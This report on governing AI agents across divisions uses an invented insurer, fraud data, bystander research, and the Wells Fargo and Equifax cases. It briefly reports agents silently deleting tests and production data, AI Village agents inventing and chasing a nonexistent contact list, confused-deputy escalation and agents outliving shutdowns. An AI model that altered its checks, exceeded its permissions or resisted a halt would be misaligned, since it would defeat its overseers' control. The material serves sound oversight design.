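Local staff who gain from a fast agent may let a problem continue, especially if their manager promised savings when asking for the agent. Judging by fraud cases, this could affect reporting. Among whistleblowers who told someone directly instead of using a formal channel, 32% went first to their own supervisor, the most common choice. Managers committed 41% of the frauds in ACFE's data. Supervisors who hear about a faulty agent are unlikely to have committed a crime, but they may well have wanted the agent and so have a reason to let the problem continue.

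Reporting one's own unit can also feel risky. Anonymous sources supplied 14% of the tips in ACFE's data. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts the same reluctance to report in a division that fears losing its agent. DORA's 2019 survey found that teams performed better where people felt safe taking risks and speaking up, and DORA recommends reviewing failures without blaming individuals. For agents, it may help to promise that if a division reports a fault early, it will get help with the repair rather than an immediate ban on the agent.

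Even honest and willing reviewers get used to a system that usually works. Suppose a handler in Tarn's home division checks 30 of its 1,500 daily payments, and 40 of the 1,500 are invalid each day. The daily sample then contains 0.8 invalid payments on average. If the handler recognizes one in five of those, finding the first takes about six days on average. If months of correct payments have made the handler less attentive, and they recognize only one in ten, it takes more than twelve days.

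False alarms can have a similar effect. In the Michigan study, Wong and colleagues warned of alert fatigue, in which staff stop responding because so few alerts matter. Yates observes that the more code people have to review at once, the less carefully they read it.

Expertise is often scarce in a small unit. The home division knows its policies, but it may have nobody who can read an agent's log or tell whether a stolen key caused a strange payment. Reviewers on the same team also tend to share assumptions, so a second reviewer may add very little. The FCA considered both manual testing and peer review prone to human error, so its review doesn't support local human checks over automated ones.

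### AI use and unstable releases

AI has made the reviewers' job harder by increasing the number of changes. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals. Respondents who used AI more heavily reported that their teams delivered more software, a reversal of the previous year's result. As in the previous year, they also reported more instability, which DORA measures by how many releases need immediate repair and how many are unplanned responses to an incident.

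DORA interprets the estimates to mean that, between two people with the same traits, environment and processes, the one who uses AI more will report higher instability but also higher code quality, according to a quote published by the analyst firm RedMonk. Both results are self-reported, so they are no more reliable than other survey responses. If they are accurate, people close to the work thought the code had improved while more releases went wrong. This may be because a person can judge a piece of code fairly well by reading it but can't see how it will interact with everything else. Similarly, a claims manager may find an agent's individual decisions sensible without seeing how they affect everything else.

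Google Cloud (2025) attributes the instability to weaknesses in the systems around the code. If a team lacks strong automated tests and fast feedback, more changes lead to more failures.

Newer figures come second-hand from *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post describing a 2026 DORA report on the return on investment from AI. Monthly incidents rose by nearly 60%, and in DORA's model the change failure rate rose from 5% to 6%. These two figures are compatible. If a team goes from 100 changes a month to 133 while its failure rate rises from 5% to 6%, its monthly failures rise from 5 to about 8, or 60%, mostly because it makes more changes. According to the post, incidents per pull request (a proposed code change) also rose by 242%, which is hard to reconcile with such a small rise in the failure rate unless the two figures come from different data.

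These measurements deserve some caution. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* (2026) argues that counting lines of code or finished tasks and asking developers how productive they feel are all flawed, each in a different way. DORA's results also concern people who use AI to write software, and an agent that settles claims may fail for other reasons. The problem of volume probably carries over, though, because an agent can make decisions faster than a central board or a colleague at the next desk can read them.

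DORA advises against adding process in response to instability, because the delay leads to larger, riskier releases. Adding another approval is still a natural response, and Amazon's disputed sign-off rule for AI-assisted code is an example.

### Central checks without central reviewers

DORA objects to people far from the work approving changes by hand. Its research supports automated checks, which a central team can own. One example it gives is a rule that blocks the release of any change that would raise computing costs above a set limit, even if a colleague has approved it. DORA also recommends building security controls into the shared platform that teams use to release software, instead of having someone do a security review of each change. Software can flag the riskiest changes so that people have time to study them properly.

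The FCA similarly found that firms that used automation, built their systems from small separate services and released changes more often had higher success rates. Of the firms that released changes at least weekly, 78% had mostly or fully automated the release process. But firms also worried about keeping control of automated testing, and Osborne Clarke notes a concern that it may not be flexible enough for changes that need special tests.

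In ACFE's data, management review, proactive data monitoring, surprise audits and a code of conduct were associated with the largest reductions in both fraud losses and fraud duration. Managers close to the work usually do the management review, while a central team could run the monitoring and the audits. Fewer than half of the organizations had data monitoring or surprise audits when the fraud occurred.

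For Tarn, the main options differ in how long they take and in what they are likely to miss.

| Check | Example at Tarn | Delay | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central approval by hand | A board reviews the database move | Up to a week | Effects that only claims staff would think of |
| Central automated check | Software blocks payments on any policy for which Tarn has sent a cancellation letter | Seconds | Faults for which nobody has written a rule |
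| Review by a colleague | A second claims specialist reads the agent's new instructions | Hours | Mistakes that the team shares, and effects on other divisions |

The automated check in the table would have stopped the invalid payments on the first night, because the list of letters doesn't depend on the database field that moved. The technology office could write and run the check, but it would probably need someone in claims to tell it about the letters.

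There is good reason for the central team to control such checks, because they offer little protection if a division's agent can change the tests it has to pass or a manager under pressure can switch them off. In the foreword to DORA's 2025 report, Kim mentions having seen AI silently delete tests and even production data. The central team can keep the checks where neither the agent nor the division can alter them, and let the division propose new ones.

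DORA would keep the advisory board but have it tell teams about changes that might affect them, help them improve how they work, and settle questions where speed conflicts with risk. Before moving the policy records, Tarn's board could notify the named owner of every agent that reads them. As soon as the new database was running, each owner could switch off payments and give the agent test claims on ten policies that customers had cancelled, all of which the faulty agent would have approved.

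## What happens when several groups are responsible for the same agent?

Several people can notice a fault without any of them reporting it, because each may assume that someone else is dealing with it. This accountability diffusion determines how much a second group of overseers adds. In the earlier calculation for two watchers, adding the center brought no benefit once each side's detection rates fell by about 42%. Nobody appears to have measured such a drop among people who oversee AI agents. The nearest evidence comes from studies of emergencies, security guards and a bank.

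### A seizure heard over an intercom

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, recruited 72 students at New York University. Each sat alone in a small room and discussed personal problems over an intercom with what seemed to be other students but were recordings. One of the recorded voices, who had mentioned that he was prone to seizures, began to stammer, asked for help, choked and went silent. The real student could leave the room and tell an assistant down the hall. Only one microphone worked at a time, so students could not tell what the other listeners were doing.

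| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students who reported before the voice stopped | Average time to report | Chance that at least one listener reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column uses Darley and Latané's formula for the chance that at least one person in a group reports, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the share of individuals who report and n is the number of listeners. The formula assumes that listeners act independently. By the time the voice stopped, a group of five was about as likely as a lone listener to have sent for help, but the group was slower. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone listeners had reported, while the calculated chance for a group of five was still zero.

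The smallest and largest groups had only 13 students each, so the 31% is only four people. Still, one extra listener cut the individual rate by about 27%, and four extra listeners cut it by 64%. If the presence of other groups affected agent overseers as strongly, two groups might still be better than one, but five could easily be worse than two.

Darley and Latané suggested that bystanders share both the duty to act and the blame for not acting, and that those who can't see the others may assume help is already coming. The students in their experiment said the other listeners had not influenced them. A company therefore can't rule out diffusion of responsibility by asking its staff whether they rely on each other. Planting a fault and seeing who reports it would be a better test.

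The students who stayed in their rooms seemed unable to decide rather than indifferent, and many had trembling hands. Nobody who had waited three minutes went on to report. Five other students were told that their fellow listener worked in a hospital emergency ward, and all five still reported. Five is too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that an expert's presence doesn't necessarily stop people from reporting when all they have to do is tell someone.

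### Fights caught on camera

In real emergencies, someone often does help. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, even though most bystanders did nothing. On average, 16 were present and just under 4 stepped in.

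Each additional bystander also multiplied the odds that somebody would intervene by 1.1. If the chance was 80% with a small crowd, ten more people would raise it to about 91%.

This is compatible with the 1968 experiment, because Philpot and colleagues measured whether anyone helped, not whether each person was less willing to help in a crowd. They counted small acts such as a calming gesture as help, and all the footage came from city centers, so the rate may be lower elsewhere. They also cite an earlier reanalysis of experiments in which larger groups gave help more often even when the bystanders couldn't see each other. That is probably the best reason to doubt that diffusion of responsibility usually cancels the advantage of having more people.

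A company monitoring software seems closer to the intercom study than to the street study. At Tarn Mutual, the invented insurer, claims staff can't see whether the technology office is examining an odd payment, and the technology office can't see whether claims staff have dismissed it. A payment on a cancelled policy also looks like any other payment, while a street fight is obvious to everyone nearby. Neither study measured how hard people look for trouble they haven't yet noticed, and that search is most of the work of detection.

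But unlike a bystander, a company can change the conditions its staff work in. If Tarn showed each reported payment on a shared screen, with the name of the person handling it and the time they started, both groups would know when nobody had taken it on.

### Many hands and more guards

Diffusion weakens people's sense of duty before or during a failure. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described a related difficulty that arises afterwards, which he called "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejected two usual answers, responsibility by rank and collective responsibility, because both distort what responsibility means. He preferred to ask what each person contributed to the outcome, and whether they acted willingly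 and knew what they were doing.

Braham and van Hees distinguish two versions of the problem. In a responsibility "void", people's combined actions lead to an outcome that none of them is responsible for. When responsibility is "fragmented", different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. If Tarn's technology office could not have known that the claims agent read the old date field, and the head of claims could not have known that the database would move, the invalid payments might be an example of a void. If the office knew but didn't warn anyone, and the head of claims had stopped the daily checks, each is responsible for part of the loss. A company can prevent some voids by making it somebody's job to know which agents read which databases.

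More overseers may also change how everyone behaves. In a 2004 article on nuclear security, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that additional guards can make a site less safe. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists his mechanisms as common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation. Common-mode error means that one flaw defeats several safeguards, as when two teams check payments against the same faulty database. Social shirking is diffusion of responsibility among the guards. Overcompensation means that people who feel safer take larger risks.

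Overcompensation is easy to overlook because the added safeguard may work as planned. Suppose central monitoring halves the time it takes to notice a fault in Tarn's claims agent. The home division feels reassured and raises the agent's limit from $2,000 to $5,000, so the average invalid payment grows from $600 to $1,500. The company then loses 25% more per fault than it did without the monitoring.

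Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that these mechanisms could make extra guards harmful, but not how often real guards slacken. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn cites interviews and other information suggesting that extra security had harmful side effects at some US nuclear plants after 2001. Bunn also points out that Sagan's argument proves only that the number of guards needs careful thought, so more guards could still bring a substantial benefit.

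### What each group knew at Wells Fargo

In the sales scandal at the US bank Wells Fargo, several control groups oversaw the same misconduct for more than a decade. Employees of the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches, opened accounts that customers had not authorized, often because they feared losing their jobs if they missed their sales goals. The way the overseers divided their work is more relevant to AI agents than the employees' motive, since software doesn't fear losing its job.

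The main account is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors published after their lawyers conducted 100 interviews and searched 35 million documents. Business units had great freedom, under the motto "run it like you own it", and each had its own risk staff. The Community Bank's senior risk officer reported to the division's head, Carrie Tolstedt, and only secondarily, by a "dotted line", to the central risk department. The bank's chief risk officer could advise, persuade and alert the board, but couldn't order a division to change anything.

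Several groups had important parts of the picture years before the public did.

| Group | What it knew | How it treated the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Investigations | By August 2004, that employees felt they could not meet sales goals without cheating | Recommended lower goals or none, but the advice apparently went no higher than the report's first readers |
| Employment lawyers | By about 2011, that sales pressure was a root cause | Concentrated on the cost and risk of individual lawsuits |
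| Human resources | In February 2013, that 935 people had left over sales violations in 2011 and 1,142 in 2012 | Had no coordinated effort to track or analyze the cases |
| Chief operational risk officer | That about 1,000 people left over violations each year | Saw it as a job for the divisions and the other control groups |
| Internal audit | In July 2012, of "a spike in egregious Sales Integrity matters" | Did not follow up |

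In a close corporate parallel to the intercom experiment, one of the auditors who received the July 2012 email warning said he assumed that its sender, the head of corporate security, was following up. The sender had written that investigators were working with several project teams on root causes, which encouraged that assumption.

The bank was quite good at detecting individual offenders, and it fired about 5,300 employees over sales violations between January 2011 and March 2016. But it failed to remove the cause of the violations. Auditors rated the detection process "Effective" in December 2013 because the bank identified violations, investigated them and dismissed those responsible. By that standard, Tarn's oversight would also look effective if staff reversed every invalid payment they found but left the agent reading the wrong field.

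The share of new checking and savings accounts in which customers deposited more than a trivial sum could have connected the cases. It fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. Customers sometimes leave accounts unused for innocent reasons, but a seven-year decline was hard to blame on a few dishonest employees.

### How much of this was diffusion?

Diffusion of responsibility explains only some of the failure. Many senior people knew about the dismissals and didn't think they were serious. They thought staff were cheating on their bonuses without harming customers. The chief executive, John Stumpf, was pleased to hear in 2013 that about 1% of the division's employees lost their jobs over violations each year, because he took this to mean that the other 99% were behaving properly. A single overseer with the same belief might have done no more than the five groups did.

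Others tried to act but met resistance. Regional managers complained for years that the goals were too high. One of them spoke to the chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, in 2012, and Tolstedt then told her to stop talking to him. In May 2015 the board's risk committee asked for the number of dismissals. It heard about 230 dismissals that resulted from one investigation, although the division had lost 2,522 people over violations in 2013 and 2014. According to the Wells Fargo directors, the division's risk officer had most likely persuaded others to remove a fuller figure from the presentation.

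These failures need different remedies. A named owner in the audit department might have followed up on the 2012 email. Getting past Tolstedt would have required independent access to her division's data and the power to overrule her. The directors also gave their interviews after the scandal, when it was more comfortable to say they had thought someone else was handling the problem than to say they hadn't thought it mattered.

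### Three lines that lean on each other

Wells Fargo used a common model called the "three lines of defense". The first line, the operating unit, manages the risks its own work creates. The second, a risk function, oversees and challenges how the unit does this. The third, internal audit, independently checks whether the other two are doing their jobs. For an AI agent at Tarn, the home division would run the agent and check its payments, a risk team would set standards and question the results, and auditors would check the work of both.

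The model is meant to give each group a clear role. People who know the work monitor it every day, and people who don't depend on its profits check for what the first group missed. The model can fit a federated arrangement well, because each line can have its own decision rights.

Critics object that each line can come to rely on the others, as happened at Wells Fargo. Loughlin depended on the Community Bank's own risk officer for information. In 2012, auditors reviewed the division's bonus plans mainly by reading the documents, without interviewing bankers, because they thought judging how the plans worked in practice was the job of the business and the risk function. For years they also audited the division's internal quality team instead of inspecting branches themselves.

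Suppose a division, a risk team and the auditors would each catch half of all faults by looking independently. Together they would miss one in eight. But if the risk team sees only the faults that the division reports, and the auditors check only whether both followed their procedures, the company still misses half, the same as if the division worked alone.

The model therefore needs at least some evidence that doesn't come through the first line. In 2014, Wells Fargo's auditors found that the division's quality team still hadn't fixed problems from 2012. After that, they stopped relying on the team's work and began their own reviews in the branches. Tarn's auditors could similarly work from its bank's list of payments instead of the home division's summary of its checks.

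Clear lines of responsibility don't guarantee that a problem has an owner. In July 2014, Wells Fargo adopted a framework that made a group within its central risk department responsible for overseeing sales practices, but nobody in the department became the designated "owner" of the problem until 2015.

### What the bank centralized

In 2016 Wells Fargo transferred 4,100 risk employees from the business units to the central risk department, and planned to transfer another 1,100 in 2017. The divisions' risk officers now reported to the chief risk officer, and their heads of human resources reported to the central department. In early 2017 the bank combined internal investigations, ethics and the oversight of sales practices and complaints in one office, which had to report to the full board at least twice a year. It also began to email customers automatically soon after an account was opened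 in their name, asking them to confirm that they had authorized it, a check that bypasses the branch, the division and its managers.

The Wells Fargo directors concluded that a strong central department is the best way to manage risk, but their own figures are weak evidence that centralization caused the improvement. Allegations and dismissals peaked in late 2013 and then fell steadily, and by 2016 customers were putting money into more than 95% of new accounts. Most of this happened before the risk staff moved. Sales goals had grown more slowly since 2013, newspapers had exposed the practices in Los Angeles, and the bank abolished the goals in October 2016.

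Some of the groups that failed were already centralized. Internal Investigations operated independently of the business units, and internal audit did not need Tolstedt's permission to ask questions. So the case is good evidence against letting a division control its own overseers, but weaker evidence that moving the overseers to headquarters is enough.

The directors also had a stake in how readers divided the blame. They admitted that the board should have centralized risk management earlier and demanded more detailed plans. But in *Here’s How Wells Fargo’s Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, Bloxham (2017) accused them of largely ignoring the board's own part. A later staff report for the House Financial Services Committee found that the bank's management and board failed to repair the damage after 2016, so new reporting lines evidently did not fix the bank's risk management quickly.

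### Do organizations with a clear owner have better controls?

Surveys suggest that organizations with a clear owner for responsible AI have more mature practices, but the evidence is thin and comes largely from firms that sell advice on the subject. The most relevant result is from the consulting firm McKinsey, which scored the maturity of organizations' responsible AI practices from 0 to 4. CBOT's *The New Priority of the Agentic Age*, a blog post from an AI vendor, reports that organizations with a clear, accountable owner scored 2.6, against 1.8 for those without. According to State of AI's *AI Governance Has a Maturity Problem*, McKinsey surveyed about 500 organizations in December 2025 and January 2026, and their average score was 2.3.

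If every organization belongs to one of the two groups, these averages imply that roughly 60% had an owner. Only about a third of all organizations reached level 3 in strategy, governance and the control of agents, so many that had an owner must have fallen short.

The survey can't support CBOT's claim that the gap comes from "a single organizational decision". A company that takes AI risks seriously will probably appoint an owner, write policies and train its staff, and any of these could raise its score. Clear ownership may itself count toward a governance score, in which case part of the gap would exist by definition. The survey also concerns one owner for an organization's whole approach to AI, not a named owner for a particular agent. Its maturity scores describe practices rather than how many faults anyone caught.

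KPMG's *As AI Agents Scale Across the Enterprise, Who Is Accountable* (2026) shows why the question is becoming more pressing. In its survey for the first quarter of 2026, 54% of organizations were deploying agents, up from 12% in 2024, and 73% used them for work that crosses several functions. The share that required a person to validate agents' outputs rose from 22% to 63% in a year. KPMG warns that ownership "becomes diffuse" as agents spread, and recommends that leaders document who owns the outcomes. KPMG sells help with assigning this ownership, and it doesn't compare organizations that have owners with those that don't. Requiring a person to validate outputs can also spread responsibility if the rule doesn't specify who that person is.

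People may also feel less responsible for decisions made by AI than for their own, a problem that Deloitte, another consulting firm, lists among the challenges for organizations. Kurtz and Krawiecka see a further gap wherever one agent delegates work to another, because companies rarely specify who is accountable for the handover. At Tarn, the head of claims might own the agent that approves a payment and a finance manager might own the agent that sends it, while nobody is responsible for the message between the two agents.

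### What a named owner needs

Naming one person as an agent's owner removes the excuse that someone else was responsible, but it does little else by itself. At Wells Fargo, Tolstedt was clearly responsible for the branches and had authority, detailed information and a long tenure. The directors found that she used these to protect the sales model. When an owner gains from an agent's results, someone outside the unit therefore needs to be able to see the same data and stop the agent, even if the owner objects.

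An owner without authority can only ask for changes, and may have to keep asking for years. Loughlin pressed the Community Bank about its sales goals from 2012 but was, in the directors' words, essentially confined to trying to "cajole and persuade". An agent's owner needs the authority to stop it at any hour. A company can check this by asking owners, without warning, to stop a test copy of the agent and timing how long they take.

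The owner also needs to receive reports of problems from several sources. At Tarn, the head of claims should receive customers' complaints, payments that staff find doubtful, and notice of changes to any database the agent reads. By Thompson's standard, it would be unfair to blame her for a fault that she had no way of knowing about or stopping, so if the company wants somebody to answer for the agent, it has to give that person the means to do so.

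The time an owner needs is easier to forget, because adding a name to a register takes little effort. If each agent takes an hour a week to review properly, someone who owns 30 agents will spend most of the working week on reviews. Kurtz and Krawiecka report that machine identities, which include simple scripts and access keys as well as agents, outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1. If a company assigned every one of them to a manager, the managers would be owners on paper but couldn't look at everything they own. The company could limit the number of agents per owner, with a lower limit for agents that move money or delete data.

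Owners also go on holiday, change jobs and leave. In May 2015, the chair of Wells Fargo's risk committee wanted Loughlin to take charge of the sales problem, but Loughlin was on vacation while others prepared and delivered the misleading presentation. If Tarn's head of claims were away for two weeks and nobody else could halt the home division's agent, the fault would cost another $336,000. A deputy with the same access would prevent that, provided both know who is on duty each day. If an owner leaves the role for good, the company could suspend the agent's credentials after a short grace period unless a successor has accepted the role.

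Everyone other than the owner still has to report what they see. A claims handler who knows that the agent has an owner may assume, like the students at the intercom, that the owner already knows about the odd payments. Tarn can make one person responsible for deciding what to do about a fault and still expect every handler to report it, even if three colleagues have probably already done so.

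## How do divided organizations fail to coordinate?

Coordination failures can harm an organization even when every group does its own job. With AI agents, they take four main forms. Nobody may have a full list of the agents, so the central team can't watch or stop the unlisted ones. A warning may not reach the person who can act on it. Business units may enforce different rules on systems they share. And agents that each behave acceptably alone may cause harm together. All four problems can get worse when each group assumes another is responsible.

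### The warning that missed its target

The 2017 data breach at the credit-reporting company Equifax is a well-documented example of a lost warning. Attackers took personal information on 148 million people, or 56% of American adults, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), which summarizes a 14-month investigation by the committee's Republican staff.

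The attackers used a flaw in Apache Struts, free software for building websites. Its developers published a fix in early March 2017, and the US government's computer emergency team warned Equifax the next day. A day later, Equifax's security staff emailed the warning to more than 400 people and told them to install the fix within 48 hours.

Equifax emailed staff a warning about a flaw in Struts, a piece of software, but the email didn't reach the people responsible for the website where consumers disputed errors in their credit records. Equifax officials said the mailing list was out of date, according to GAO's *Data Protection* (2018). Senate investigators later found that the developer who knew the site used Struts wasn't on the list, and that the developer's manager was but didn't pass the warning on. A week after the warning, Equifax scanned its network for the flaw, but the scan missed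 the dispute site. Attackers were inside Equifax's systems from May to July.

Equifax had a device that inspected network traffic for signs of an attack, but it couldn't read encrypted traffic throughout the 2017 attack because its digital certificate had expired. The House Oversight Committee found that the certificate had gone unrenewed for 19 months, while Equifax officials told GAO that it had expired about ten months before the breach. When staff replaced it in late July, they noticed suspicious traffic almost at once. More than 300 of the company's certificates had expired, including 79 for monitoring its most important web domains.

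The company's security chief reported to the chief legal officer, while the technology chief ran the systems that needed fixing. The House Oversight Committee concluded that unclear lines of authority had left "an execution gap between IT policy development and operation". Separating the two jobs can make sense, because a security chief who reports to the technology chief may find it hard to insist on a fix that interrupts the technology chief's own projects. But someone then has to check that each fix the security chief orders has reached every system the technology chief runs.

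### What failed at the center and what failed locally

Most of the failures at Equifax were in central functions, so the case is not mainly one of careless local staff ignoring a central order.

| What failed | Where | Equivalent at Tarn Mutual |
|---|---|---|
| The mailing list was out of date | Center | The notice about the new policy database doesn't reach the head of claims |
| A manager didn't pass on the warning | Local | The head of claims gets the notice but doesn't tell the person who maintains the agent |
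| The scan missed the dispute site | Center | A standard test of the new database doesn't include the claims agent |
| The certificate expired | Center | The technology office's payment monitoring stops, and nobody notices |
| Attackers could get from the dispute site to unrelated databases | Center | An agent that needs only home policies can also read motor and travel records |

Giving the center more authority would have done little about an old mailing list. The center had issued a clear order with a 48-hour deadline, but it had no reliable way to find every system the order applied to or to learn which ones still had the flaw. Senate investigators found that a 2015 internal audit had already reported that Equifax had no comprehensive inventory of its IT systems and relied on an "honor system" for installing fixes.

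A notice sent to many teams can easily miss one, even when each message nearly always arrives. Suppose Tarn, the invented insurer, has 20 teams whose agents read the policy database, and a notice reaches the right person in each team 95% of the time. All 20 will get it only 36% of the time. If every team has to reply before the technology office moves the database, the office will know which teams are missing, but only if it knows about all 20.

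The flaw in Struts was public, so local developers could also have learned of it from the software's announcements, without the email. Similarly, the owner of an agent could subscribe to notices from the company that supplies the agent's model.

Both official accounts have limits. GAO relied on documents from Equifax and its security consultant and interviews with company officials, and didn't independently verify the company's controls. Equifax also had reason to blame an out-of-date list, which sounds more forgivable than years of neglect. The company dismissed a senior technology manager for not forwarding an email that hundreds of others had also received. The case is a better guide to how a warning gets lost between two corporate departments than to how headquarters and autonomous divisions work together.

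### How complete are the lists of agents?

It is hard to say how many organizations have a complete list of their AI agents or run them all on one central platform. Published figures come largely from vendors, many of which sell tools for finding agents. Survey answers are also hard to interpret because managers can't count agents that nobody has told them about. Managers may say their company's list is complete because the company looked carefully or because it never looked. A company that reports an incomplete list may have just searched its network and found agents it didn't know it had.

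A central platform raises a similar problem. If only 90 of a company's 100 agents run on the platform, its dashboard will list those 90 and give no sign that 10 are missing. To find the other 10, the company has to compare the list with other evidence, such as records of access keys, payments to AI suppliers and traffic to those suppliers' servers.

Official audits are more informative, though they cover AI in general rather than agents. US law requires federal agencies to publish inventories of how they use AI. In December 2023, GAO reported that 20 of the 23 agencies it reviewed had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses in total, and that 15 of the 20 inventories contained incomplete or inaccurate data. Companies that have no such duty and expect no audit may well do worse. An agent is also easier to miss than a whole project, because an employee can set one up in an afternoon.

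*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, describes another way agents can be left off the list. Suppliers are building agent functions into everyday office software, so employees with no technical training get them by default. Perhaps nobody at the company decided to deploy an agent, so nobody thinks to register one.

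### How Indiana University found 1,500 servers

Indiana University had the same problem with servers. Its schools and laboratories ran many of their own, some in converted closets, and the university's CIO had no direct authority over the staff who managed them. The CIO, Brad Wheeler, and his chief of staff, Dan Calarco, described the university's solution in EDUCAUSE Review in 2016.

A policy adopted in May 2013 required every unit to list its servers, assess the risks and write a plan to reduce them. The units found more than 5,000 servers, including about 1,500 (roughly 30%) that the central security office was supposed to help protect but hadn't known about. More than 700 servers were outside the university's secure data centers, and the inventory led units to move or retire some of them, reducing that number by 33%.

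The policy required units to use central services "to the greatest extent practicable", but a laboratory could keep a server that had to connect directly to its equipment. The head of a unit that kept its own servers had to show that the unit could look after them, and formally accept the remaining risk. The university modeled this step on its financial practice, in which deans already certified their units' accounts every year. A panel of three or four IT professionals then reviewed each plan, including at least one from central IT, one from another department's IT staff and one from the security office.

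This is a federated arrangement in which the center can require a list and the units keep most of the choices. It also gave the units a reason to finish their reviews. Shortly before the two-year deadline, the central office had approved 101 of 107 reviews and was about to report the total to the trustees. After a meeting, several deans asked anxiously whether theirs was among the six not yet approved.

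The evidence is limited because Wheeler and Calarco were describing their own policy, and they report fewer exposed servers, not fewer breaches. A server in a data center is probably safer from thieves and power cuts, but it can still run software with a known flaw. The university also had advantages that others may lack. It had spent over $32 million on a data center in 2009 and lowered the cost of using it before the policy began. Its staff were used to following rules, including one on which space heaters they could use. Colleagues at other universities told Wheeler and Calarco that having a policy there wouldn't mean people followed it.

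Agents would need a much faster schedule. The first round of reviews took two years, and the policy repeats them every two years. If a company created 20 agents a month and reviewed its list that rarely, up to 480 new agents could be missing from the list by the next review. A company would need to search for new agents continuously and use the slower reviews for the ones with the most access.

Asking a unit head to accept a risk also has a flaw, because the unit may not bear the whole loss. A break-in through one department's server can harm the entire university. If Tarn's travel division accepts the risk of an agent that can change every customer's record, the home and motor divisions are exposed to that risk without having agreed to it. The travel division should be free to accept risks to its own work, but the center or the other divisions need a say when the agent can damage something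 the divisions share.

### Different rules for a shared system

Before the policy, Indiana's auditors kept finding rule violations on locally managed servers. Many of the departments' IT administrators wanted to reduce the risks but lacked the training or the time, according to EDUCAUSE Review. The same rules applied to every department, but each department's compliance depended on what its administrators could manage.

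When divisions share a system, one lax division can undo much of the others' care. Suppose ten divisions run agents that can change the same customer database, and strict rules give each division a 2% chance per year of damaging it. The chance that at least one does so is about 18%. If one division has looser rules and a 20% chance, the total rises to 33%. Even if the other nine tightened their rules until their own risk was zero, the chance of damage would still be 20%.

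That is a reason for common rules on shared data and credentials, but not on everything. Tarn's motor and home divisions can reasonably have different payment limits, because cars and houses cost different amounts to repair. The center has less reason to interfere with a rule if its failure would harm only the division that set it.

Units can also apply the same rule differently because they use the same word for different things. Reid and colleagues call this "semantic divergence". The agent that fills in a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" may interpret the label differently from the agent that reads it. Each agent follows its instructions, so neither reports an error.

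### Agents that are safe alone

Reid and colleagues sort systems of interacting agents by how much governance the agents share. Under "singular governance", one organization governs every agent and can change any of them. Under "federated governance", several organizations each govern their own agents and agree on common rules. Federated governance in this sense differs from federated ownership inside one organization.

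The two can overlap, because Reid and colleagues allow an "organisation" to be a division or even a team. If Tarn's technology office can inspect and change both claims agents, the company has singular governance. If each division controls its own agent and the technology office can only propose common rules, Tarn is closer to two organizations that have signed an agreement, even though it has one chief executive. It would have some of the problems that separate companies have, such as incompatible logs and agents whose design the other division can't see.

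When one organization governs all the agents, harmful interactions can still occur, but the organization can apply most of the remedies itself. One common failure begins when an agent hands work to another in ordinary prose. In an example from Reid and colleagues, an employee asks a company's chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot sends a booking agent an accurate request that omits the departure airport and ticket class. The booking agent fills the gaps with assumptions that are usually right, but this time it books a business-class seat from the wrong city. If the chatbot had to fill in a form with a field for each detail, the booking agent would see the empty fields and ask. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which about one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from this kind of miscoordination.

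Errors can also become more convincing as they spread. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on different companies' models share a digital workspace, an agent running OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts in mid-2025. Another agent looked for the list and created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. One operator ran the whole workspace, so central authority alone didn't stop the error quickly. In such cases, it helps to record who created each file and on what evidence.

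Adding a second agent to check the first may give less protection than it seems to. Reid and colleagues cite research on more than 350 models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had four possible answers, their wrong answers would match by chance about a third of the time. Two divisions that choose their AI models separately can therefore still have agents that make many of the same mistakes.

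Permissions can fail across units as well. An agent that isn't allowed to do something may ask an agent that is, and the second may treat the request as an approved instruction, which security specialists call the "confused deputy" problem. Shutdowns can also fail. If Tarn's home division halts an agent that has delegated work to three others, those may keep running unless the halt reaches them too. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents check that they still have authority at every sensitive step, that shutdowns pass down the chain of delegation, and that delegated agents expire automatically.

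All this may still be uncommon inside companies. Reid and colleagues spoke with people at insurers, banks, online marketplaces and startups, and found that in mid-2026 companies rarely connected agents by design. None had deliberately linked different agents across several business functions. But the sample was small, and agents can affect each other without a deliberate link, since agents that work for different employees already use the same documents, calendars and code.

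### One word with two meanings

Suppose Tarn's home division gets an agent that reads the paperwork for storm claims. When the papers are complete, it marks the claim "verified" in a shared file. If the storm also damaged the customer's car, it opens a motor claim and marks that "verified" too. In the motor division, "verified" has always meant that a person inspected the damage, so the motor agent pays those claims at once.

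A storm produces 200 such motor claims, averaging $1,500 each. An inspector would normally have rejected one in ten, so Tarn loses about 200 × 0.1 × $1,500 = $30,000. Neither agent made a mistake, and both pass their own division's tests. The home agent correctly recognizes complete paperwork, and the motor agent correctly pays claims marked "verified".

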